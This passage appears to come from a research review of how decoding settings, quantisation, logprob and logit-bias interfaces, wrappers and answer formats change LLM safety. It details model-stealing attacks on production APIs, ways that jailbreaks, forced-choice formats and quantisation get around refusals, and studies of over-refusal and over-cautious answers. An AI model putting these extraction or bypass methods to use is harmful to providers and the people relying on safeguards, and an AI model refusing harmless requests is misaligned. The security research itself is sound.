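RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, applies their test during training. After a first round of ordinary unlearning, the model answers every question in the forget set many times (20 on TOFU). RULE then adds the answers that leak to the forget set and trains the model again. Three rounds took about two hours on TOFU.

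The 4.1% at k = 128 is about 16 of the 400 test questions. RULE also had the best score on the retained material. The result was much weaker on MUSE-News, where leakage rose from 15% at k = 1 to 68% at k = 128, compared with 12% and 79% for BLUR-NPO. The score on retained material there was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the original model.

One difference between the two experiments may explain much of this. On TOFU, RULE was trained on the same questions later used in the test, with the same kind of score for finding leaks. For MUSE-News, the researchers wrote separate training questions and checked that none overlapped with the test. The MUSE-News result is probably closer to what a developer could expect, because attackers choose their own questions.

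RULE's TOFU score is also far below the retrained model's. That overshoots if the aim is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data. If a model avoids the right answer more often than chance would predict, that pattern could even reveal information about the answer.

### Temperature and trained refusals

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can also leave some chance that the model will comply, even when a refusal is the most likely answer. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PreSafe, a method that trains models that write out their reasoning before answering to decide whether to refuse before that reasoning begins. On 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, PreSafe cut the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from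 64.4% to 18.8%, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

The PreSafe paper also reports tests of two models trained with PreSafe at different temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Attacks succeeded more often as each setting allowed more randomness. Temperature had the largest effect, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose markedly at temperatures above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though very high values still made the models less safe. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact numbers for each setting. It also has no matching curves for the models before PreSafe, so it's unclear whether the training becomes less effective at high temperatures or the models become more compliant in general.

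Temperature mattered most here, while top-p mattered most in the unlearning study, but the two findings needn't conflict, because how important one setting looks depends on the values of the others. If Chen and colleagues kept top-p near its default of 0.95 while they changed the temperature, nearly all plausible tokens remained available for sampling, so changing the temperature could have a large effect.

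Raising the temperature can make a model's responses to harmful requests less consistent without increasing full compliance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, producing 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Across the four models, however, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may be too incoherent to help anyone.

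The trends may differ because Larsen used plain requests, while the PreSafe test on WildJailbreak used prompts written to get around refusals. The changing labels matter more than the average when an attacker can resend a request, because a model that refuses nine times out of ten still complies once.

### Temperature zero on a real server

Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Larsen's 5.1% at temperature 0 includes some errors by the judge, but part of it probably comes from the hardware, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS*. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can slightly change the total. That order can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. If a model writing a recipe gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 as the next word and "butter"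 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can make "butter" the more probable word, and everything after it may differ too.

An attacker can't easily control this, and it affects only near-ties. But it shows that an API's behaviour depends on choices that never appear in a request. Providers make larger choices of this kind to save money, and can change them without telling anyone.

### Rounding the weights

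Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so the model needs less memory and runs faster. Libon and colleagues don't list precision as an interface component, since it changes the model itself. A test still has to hold precision fixed, because an attacker interacts with whichever version the provider runs.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain why rounding a model's weights could undo unlearning. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is max|W| / 2^(N−1), where max|W| is the largest absolute weight in a block. If max|W| is 0.8, the gap is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves another weight from 0.23 to 0.24, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.23125 and 0.2375, so part of the change survives. Developers keep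 these changes small to protect the rest of the model's knowledge, so rounding can easily erase them.

Two studies tested this on MUSE-News with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and nominally the same methods. Both methods here include training on the retain set. Verbatim scores measure how closely the model reproduces the forgotten articles, and knowledge scores measure how well it answers questions about them.

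| Study and method | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 4 bits | Knowledge, full precision | Knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GradDiff | 0.0 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, NPO | 0.3 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| Abitante and colleagues, GradDiff | 52.2 | 42.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| Abitante and colleagues, NPO | 26.9 | 23.9 | 52.1 | 47.6 |
| Abitante and colleagues, no unlearning | 56.9 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 55.1 |

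In the first study, the model recovered both the forgotten material and material it was supposed to keep. GradDiff's score on the retain set rose from 34.2 to 47.7. This supports the rounding explanation, since ordinary damage from compression would have lowered that score.

In the second study, quantisation restored none of the removed knowledge, although the paper says quantised models revert to their earlier state. GradDiff had removed very little at full precision, so there was little to recover. NPO had roughly halved the verbatim score, and that reduction remained after quantisation. The two studies' results may differ because of how strongly each team trained its models, since rounding is less likely to erase larger changes to the weights.

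Other results also vary by method. *QUAIL* reports recovery above 80% in some settings, while two newer methods largely avoid it. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, at 4 bits, verbatim recall rose 4.69 points on MUSE-News and fell slightly on the benchmark's book data. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. A provider that plans to serve a compressed unlearned model therefore has to test the compressed version.

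Refusals can disappear in the same way. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format across six small models. In nine of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. In the worst case, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 points under GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, while its quality score rose, so a provider that checked only answer quality would have missed the change.

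Seven of the nine used GPTQ or a similar method called AWQ. Under Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, refusal as scored by the judge model changed by less than 3 points in every model, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict the damage. Earlier research is also mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found moderate quantisation may make a model harder to jailbreak.

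### A serving change that made no difference

Speculative decoding speeds up a large "target" model by using a small "draft" model to propose several tokens at a time. The target model checks these tokens together and keeps those it accepts. If the draft model has weaker safety training, some of its preferences might still affect the output despite this check.

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) looked for this effect in Llama and Qwen models. The main experiment had 16,783 samples, with three pairs of target and draft models, two rules for accepting tokens, and drafts of 1 to 12 tokens. It compared the target's answers with and without the draft model on harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Another 48,072 samples covered further variations, and 44,066 of these had a matching control.

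With the strict acceptance rule, 90.7% of the answers were byte-for-byte identical with and without the draft. Of the 267 that differed, 10 received a different safety label. In 25 of 27 comparisons, a statistical test showed that the rates with and without the draft were within 3 percentage points of each other. The other two comparisons were on knowledge tests where both versions had exactly the same score, and the statistical test's formula does not work in that case.

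The most informative variation used a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal draft model. But the unchanged target model produced the same output with either draft model in all 4,006 samples. At temperature 0, the target keeps a proposed token only if it would have picked that token itself, so a bad draft model slows generation without changing the output.

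Switching to a different 16-bit number format, bf16, changed roughly half of the answers, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points. This result is weaker evidence than the byte-for-byte match, because a single comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 7 to 8 points or more.

A provider can reasonably give speculative decoding a low priority when it tests a model served at temperature 0. The experiment didn't cover higher temperatures, where the strict rule should in theory still preserve the target model's probabilities. The looser rule, which trades some accuracy for speed, gives the draft model more room to influence the answer there.

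## Output channels: how logprobs and logit bias together exposed hidden model details

In the failures described so far, an attacker got better answers out of a model. The logprobs an API returns can also reveal facts about the model itself that providers usually keep secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, gives no details of the model's size or architecture.

Until March 2024, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Withholding the rest helped keep model details confidential, whether or not OpenAI intended it to. Two groups independently found that the logit bias parameter could undo this protection. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used logprobs and logit bias together to measure the width of five OpenAI models and to copy the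 final layer of two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used nearly the same method.

### Why full lists of logits reveal a model's width

A language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, its hidden state. The number h is the hidden dimension, or width, and it usually rises with the model's total size. The final layer multiplies the hidden state g by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

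z = W g

W has one row per token and h columns. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that is 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of 1, and its output matrix W contains the numbers 2, −1 and 3. A hidden state of 1 gives the logits (2, −1, 3), and a hidden state of 2 gives (4, −2, 6). Every list of logits the model can produce lies on one line in three-dimensional space. With a width of 2, the lists would lie on a plane. In the Llama model, lists of 32,000 logits all lie in a subspace of 4,096 dimensions. Once someone has collected 4,096 linearly independent lists, every further list is a weighted sum of those.

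An attacker can therefore send more than h random prompts, stack the lists of logits in a matrix and count how many are independent. Rounding errors complicate the count because they make every list slightly independent of the others. Singular value decomposition handles this by measuring how far the data extend in each direction, from largest to smallest. These measurements drop sharply where the signal ends and the rounding errors begin. For a Pythia model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047. They came within 1 of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and further checks showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

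An attacker can find the model's hidden width, h, from the logits of slightly more than h tokens. With logits for the whole vocabulary, the same decomposition also gives the final layer's weight matrix, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

### Lifting hidden tokens into the top five

Five logprobs per position were far too few for this calculation, especially because the five tokens changed from prompt to prompt. But OpenAI's API let customers add a bias to as many as 300 tokens. A large positive bias lifted any chosen token into the top five, so the API returned its logprob. The bias distorted that logprob, but the attacker could correct for it.

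Let R be the token that is most likely without any bias, and let i be a token the attacker wants to measure. The attacker adds a bias B to token i. If S is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary after the bias, the API returns

y(R) = z(R) − log S

y(i) = z(i) + B − log S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S, which the attacker can't see, and leaves

z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

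Carlini and colleagues print this identity with −B, but the definitions give +B, and the formula that Finlayson and colleagues derive agrees.

Suppose R has a logit of 8 and i has a logit of −3. A bias of 20 raises token i to 17, so the API returns a logprob of about 0 for i and about −9 for R. The identity gives −9 − 0 + 20 = 11, which is the true gap. The attacker learns only the gaps between logits, but these are enough to measure the model's width, because adding the same number to every logit in a list changes the measured width by at most 1.

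One call can lift four tokens and leave the fifth place for R, so each logit takes a quarter of a call. A full list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 calls. Finding a width of 4,096 requires only a table of logits slightly larger than 4,096 by 4,096, which takes about 4.2 million calls. Both groups also found a way to get five logits from each call without R. In practice, rounding errors made this method worse, and Carlini and colleagues needed 0.64 calls per logit.

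Finlayson and colleagues also had to deal with identical requests to OpenAI's API returning slightly different logprobs. They treated the API as a handful of slightly different copies of the model, with each request going to one at random. To identify which copy had answered, they left a second token unbiased. The difference between the logprobs of two unbiased tokens stays the same however the other tokens are biased, so it can be used to recognise the copy. With four copies, this raises the number of calls needed for a full list to about 133,000.

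### A pair that OpenAI had already banned

In 2023 OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with echo, a parameter that returns the prompt along with the answer. The combination had given logprobs for every position in the prompt, so one long request could replace many short ones. Customers could still use either feature alone.

After the ban, Carlini and colleagues recovered much of this saving with another combination that OpenAI still allowed. They used logit bias to give one token the largest bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then wrote the first token repeatedly, with the other four just below it in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the preceding text, so every position counted as a new prompt, and a call that generated m tokens returned 4m logits.

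### What the attack cost

OpenAI permitted the attack on five of its models and confirmed that the measured widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues withheld two of the widths at OpenAI's request. They copied the final layer of only ada and babbage, and estimated what it would cost to copy the others.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
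| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues did publish a figure for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only raise the count. For that guess to be right, about 500 of the nearly 6,000 outputs they collected would have to be faulty, so it is much less secure than the confirmed results. From the guessed width, they also inferred that the model had around 7 billion active parameters.

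Neither group thought the leak did much harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen final layer, and the method can't recover earlier layers because they aren't linear. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might want to keep the leak, since outsiders could use it to check which model an API is serving. Still, showing only five logprobs had completely failed to keep the width secret.

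### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues notified the providers in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers' blog post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), describes both changes as limits on using logprobs and logit bias in the same query.

OpenAI's customers noticed the change before they had an explanation. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one reported that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user dated the change to about 4 March and said the API now showed 20 logprobs instead of 5.

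After this change, a token ranked 50,000th does not appear in the visible list, however large its bias, so the attacker has no y(i) to put into the identity. Most customers lost little because they could still use both features. The user in the first thread, however, had relied on large biases to see the logprobs of a chosen set of tokens and could no longer do so.

A tester would want to check whether, after such a fix, the API reports the original logprob of whichever token it generates. If it does, an attacker can force any chosen token with a bias of 100 and read its original logprob, using one call per logit. To prevent this, the API has to hide the logprobs of unlikely tokens even when it generates them.

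### Why a ban on the pair doesn't close the channel

Logit bias leaks information even when the API returns no logprobs, because the attacker can still see which token the model picks. This lets the attacker measure how far a token's logit is below the top one. If the gap is 11, a bias of 16 at temperature 0 makes the model pick the token, so the attacker learns that the gap is less than 16. A bias of 8 fails, so the gap is more than 8. A bias of 12 works and 10 fails, which puts the gap between 10 and 12. Each call halves the remaining range. Better versions of this search bias many tokens at once, so the token the model picks reveals something about all of them.

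Carlini and colleagues measured how many calls each kind of API required and to how many binary digits the recovered logits were correct:

| What the API offers | Calls per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and the top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Logit bias of 0 or −1 only, and the top logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias, no logprobs (simple search) | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias, no logprobs (best search) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

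Removing logprobs multiplies the number of calls by about 15 and reduces precision by 5 bits. The remaining 18 bits are probably enough to find the width, since the original attack worked on open models that compute in 16-bit numbers.

The second row shows how little an attacker needs when a bias does alter the returned logprobs. Lowering the logit of token t by 1 makes every other token slightly more likely. If the logprob of the top token goes from y to y′, the probability of t was

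p(t) = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

A token with a probability of 1% changes the top logprob by about 0.006, which is easy to see, but one with a probability of one in a million changes it by less than 0.000001. Rounding can hide a change that small, which is why the method has low precision. OpenAI's change blocks this method too, because the top logprob no longer moves.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both features cut the overall cost by a factor of ten. By that estimate, banning their combined use would have raised the cost of finding gpt-3.5-turbo-1106's width from $800 to about $8,000. That might deter a curious student, but a competitor could easily pay it.

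Banning two features from being used together still allows each to be used alone. The attacker moves to the easiest configuration that remains, so the ban stops the leak only if neither feature reveals the secret without the other. Logprobs and logit bias interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the setting of the other, but logit bias also leaked hidden model details by itself.

An attacker may also need to make the extra calls only once. Finlayson and colleagues showed that after someone has mapped a model's subspace, they can calculate any new full list of logits from just h of them, where h is the model's hidden width. For a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that cuts the calls per list by a factor of about 24. The map can be shared, and it works until the provider changes the final layer. Full lists also have other uses, such as reconstructing a hidden prompt.

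Removing logit bias is a stronger measure. Anthropic had never offered it, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted words and keep answers in a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. That would be safe only if the list were short or the API computed logprobs before applying it. Otherwise an attacker could forbid the top few tokens, read the next few, and work down through the vocabulary.

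"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" considers limiting the number of requests that can use logit bias for each prompt, which would require tracking requests across accounts. A provider can also disguise the model's hidden width by adding random noise in extra dimensions. In the paper, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

### What logprobs reveal without logit bias

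In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full logprob lists from an API without logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack that estimates a model's width without recovering those lists. It needs only the logprob of each token the model generates.

The attacker can't choose which token the model outputs, but the calculation needs values for the same tokens under many prompts. NightVision therefore uses 20,000 prompts of five random characters, such as emoji and Braille, after which almost any token might come next. It sets the temperature to 2 to spread the probabilities further and samples each prompt up to a million times. It then discards prompts and tokens with missing values to leave a complete table. The sizes in this table fade gradually instead of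 dropping sharply, so the estimate is rougher.

Across 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%, but some were off by 50% or more. An error of 23% is nearly enough to mistake a width of 4,096 for one of 5,120, and both sizes occur in the Llama family.

The attack needs 12 to 190 times as many tokens as one with logit bias, with a median of about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, the median attack would cost at least $40,000. At the largest budget, the attack takes 20 billion calls, more than a thousand times the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaign against Claude, so an ordinary limit on requests would be a serious obstacle. Capping the temperature at 1 or returning values only for the most likely tokens would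 also seriously hinder the attack. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves and did not attack a commercial API.

They also estimated the number of layers and parameters from response times, using long prompts and very short answers. When the method was given the model's true width, these estimates were off by about 50% on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters. No API parameter turns off response time as an output channel. However, the method was calibrated on a known serving setup and would be less reliable on others.

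A much cheaper attack reveals numerical precision, which providers seldom disclose. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to infer the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. Each logprob at a given position equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 different numbers, so if the logits use one, the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. The attacker adds each candidate to the other 19 logprobs. If one candidate turns all 19 into numbers that the format can represent, the logits very probably had that format.

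This method gave 32-bit logits for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0, and 16-bit logits in the bf16 format for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It covers only the logits, so it can't show whether a provider has compressed the weights to 4 bits, the change that restored some unlearned knowledge. But it needs only logprobs, so banning their use with logit bias or any other feature wouldn't stop it. Returning only one logprob per position would stop it, because the attacker needs several from the same position, which share a constant.

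### Which APIs still return logprobs

Ellis and colleagues describe most commercial APIs as returning a single logprob per token, but many return more. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs, with between 5 and 20 per position. These included all available models from xAI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. There is no reason to hide the width of an open-weight model, because anyone can find it by downloading the model.

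OpenAI's newer models differ in their support for logprobs, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna do. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers compared results for models released between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per position with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one, and requests for two or more produced a server error, although one customer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. A tester has to send the requests to find out how many logprobs an attacker could get.

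Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to understand the model's choices. Google later withdrew them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return logprobs. They still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

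Withdrawing logprobs also removes a cheap way for customers to notice that a provider has changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of further training from the logprobs of one generated token. Checking a model this way every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

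## Processing between the model and the user: wrappers, answer formats and filters

Logprobs and logit bias act on a single call to a model, and most people never make such a call themselves. They use a product in which other software prepares the request, may call the model several times, and checks or changes the answer before showing it. These steps can change how safe the answers are even when the model stays the same:

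- An agent wrapper, or scaffold, is a program that calls the model repeatedly to finish a task. It may split the task into parts or have the model check its own work.
- A required answer format limits the reply to, say, one of four options or the fields of a form.
- An input filter examines the request before the model receives it. Some products also add a safety reminder to the request.
- Output filters, truncation and summaries of reasoning act on what the model has written.

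An attacker with an API key can bypass any step that a customer adds, such as OpenAI's optional moderation model, but not a step that the provider applies to everyone.

### Six models in three wrappers

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared the answers of six models through the direct API and through three wrappers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. The wrappers were simple versions of common designs:

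- ReAct lets the model think, use a calculator, a text search or a notepad, and think again, for up to five rounds.
- The multi-agent wrapper has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, the workers, answer these, and a final call combines their answers.

BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions that test for reliance on stereotypes. If a question's passage doesn't contain the answer, the right choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions. The sycophancy benchmark has 500 questions in which a user states a view, and the model passes if it doesn't simply agree. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, with 375 harmless requests that look dangerous, which the model should answer, and 125 harmful ones, which it should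 refuse.

Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The sycophancy questions in the original plan turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras registered a replacement set and kept the old one as a control. Gringras had to exclude 2,696 of the 62,808 answers, 2,000 of them because the wrong Gemini model had answered the sycophancy questions, which left 60,112.

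Through the direct API, 75.9% of answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions. The table shows the change in percentage points with each wrapper.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

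A drop of 7.3 points means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. For the other two wrappers, Gringras used an equivalence test. A study may find no difference only because it was too small, so an equivalence test sets a margin in advance, here 2 points either way, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. The interval was −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent wrapper, so both passed.

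That result holds only for the average. Just four of the 12 individual comparisons in the table passed the same test. The multi-agent wrapper's −0.8 combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on two other benchmarks, so it would badly mislead a company worried about biased answers.

The BBQ loss occurred because the models became too cautious. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where "unknown" was right, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage gave the answer. In a follow-up with 600 questions, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only how strongly the prompts told the model to look for bias. The strongest wording lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, while neutral wording changed it by less than 4. Testers should therefore record a wrapper's internal prompts as part of the configuration.

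The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench should also be read carefully, because the combined score doesn't separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of the harmless requests, down from 57.1%, which counts as an improvement. But Llama 4 refused 83.2% of the harmful requests, down from 94.4%, and that drop matters more to anyone relying on refusals as a defence.

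### Opposite movements on the same questions

Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek's by 15.1, but raised Gemini's and Llama 4's by just under 1 point each. The models differed most on sycophancy, although the average hardly changed. The table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's view.

| Model | Direct API | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
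| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

With the wrapper, every model except GPT-5.2 scored between 29.8% and 33.4%, although their direct scores had ranged from 11% to 49%. The wrapper removed most of the difference between them, so a buyer who chose Opus over Llama for its direct score would have gained almost nothing.

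Gringras suggests that what the model wrote into its sub-questions may explain this. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sub-question sets, and Llama in a quarter. When Opus did so, it resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the analysis wasn't planned and the questions where Opus repeated the view may differ in other ways. DeepSeek repeated users' views most often, yet lost only 4.2 points.

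### The missing answer options

Map-reduce did most of its damage on BBQ and TruthfulQA, which are both multiple-choice. For example, a question might offer two people's names and "not answerable" as options. The model splits it into sub-questions about the passage, and the workers answer these without knowing that "not answerable" was an option. The final call includes the whole question again, but it has to fit the workers' answers to the options.

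Gringras traced 150 questions through the wrapper. Answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. The options reached the first worker in none of 150 cases, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. To test whether the missing options caused the losses, Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions on five models. The table gives the number of safe answers.

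| Model | Direct API | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of Opus's loss, 40% of GPT-5.2's and none of Llama's. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most models, though the added note may also have contributed to the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the losses, since scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when Gringras had models reason at length with the question left whole.

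The name "map-reduce" is also too broad to specify a configuration. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, the study's version lost 28 points, while a version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, lost 4. The workers in the LangChain version could see the original question.

### Why multiple-choice and open answers score differently

Gringras also gave five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

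| Benchmark | Multiple-choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Except for the facts about AI, the gaps range from about 5 to 20 points. They can change which model looks best, as GPT-5.2 had the top sycophancy score with options and Opus 4.6 had it without them.

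Part of the gap comes from behaviour, since a model can't pick a flattering option it isn't shown. But the scoring also changed. A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded open answers using separate instructions for each benchmark. A judge may well rate a vague, hedged reply as safe, even though the reply has no letter for a program to match. The study's results don't show how much of the gap each cause explains, so they don't establish that models are 20 points less sycophantic in open conversation.

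The scoring method alone can produce large apparent effects. An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals. Rescoring with a judge model reversed two of five exploratory findings and cut the estimate of how often the wrappers' intermediate calls leaked information from 39.3% to 4.4%. In a side test, the scoring program counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer letter. The gap between two agent toolkits was 48 points with this error and 15 after Gringras fixed it.

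Truncation had a smaller effect of the same kind. Gemini's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens through one gateway, where 3.0% of its multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.6% elsewhere. ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice score by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were excluded.

None of these benchmarks involves an attacker. The harmful requests are plain, and nobody rewords them after a refusal. The study measures how well trained behaviour holds up when the setup around the model changes, but a defence has to pass a harder test. A wrapper that doesn't change the scores could still help someone split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and one that sharply lowers TruthfulQA scores might not weaken refusals at all.

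### Formats with no way to refuse

A required format can matter more when someone wants a harmful answer. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 300 harmful questions in English and Chinese, either as open questions or as a choice among options that were all harmful. The average share of English answers with concrete harmful detail was 5.0% for the open version and 51.7% for a version that required a choice and a reason. The judge instructions were the same for both versions, so scoring is a less likely explanation here than in the wrapper study.

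Adding the option "I refuse to answer" cut GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 34.3% to 1.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Developers who require a fixed format can easily include a way to decline, though they would need to check that their model uses it.

### Which filter stops which attack

Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, built four small test servers to find out which defence works against which kind of attack. The first had no defences. The second had a text filter that looked for eight patterns typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The third had usage limits: a cap on answer length, a single permitted model and at most five requests a second. The fourth had the filter and the usage limits, plus a login for its tools and the removal of passwords and personal data. All four servers returned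 scripted replies and did not run a language model.

An automated scanner then sent 17 attack prompts in five categories. The table shows how many weaknesses it found. Ten repeat runs gave identical results.

| Server | Jailbreaks | Sensitive data | Open tools | System prompt leaks | Overuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Text filter | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
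| Usage limits | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All defences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

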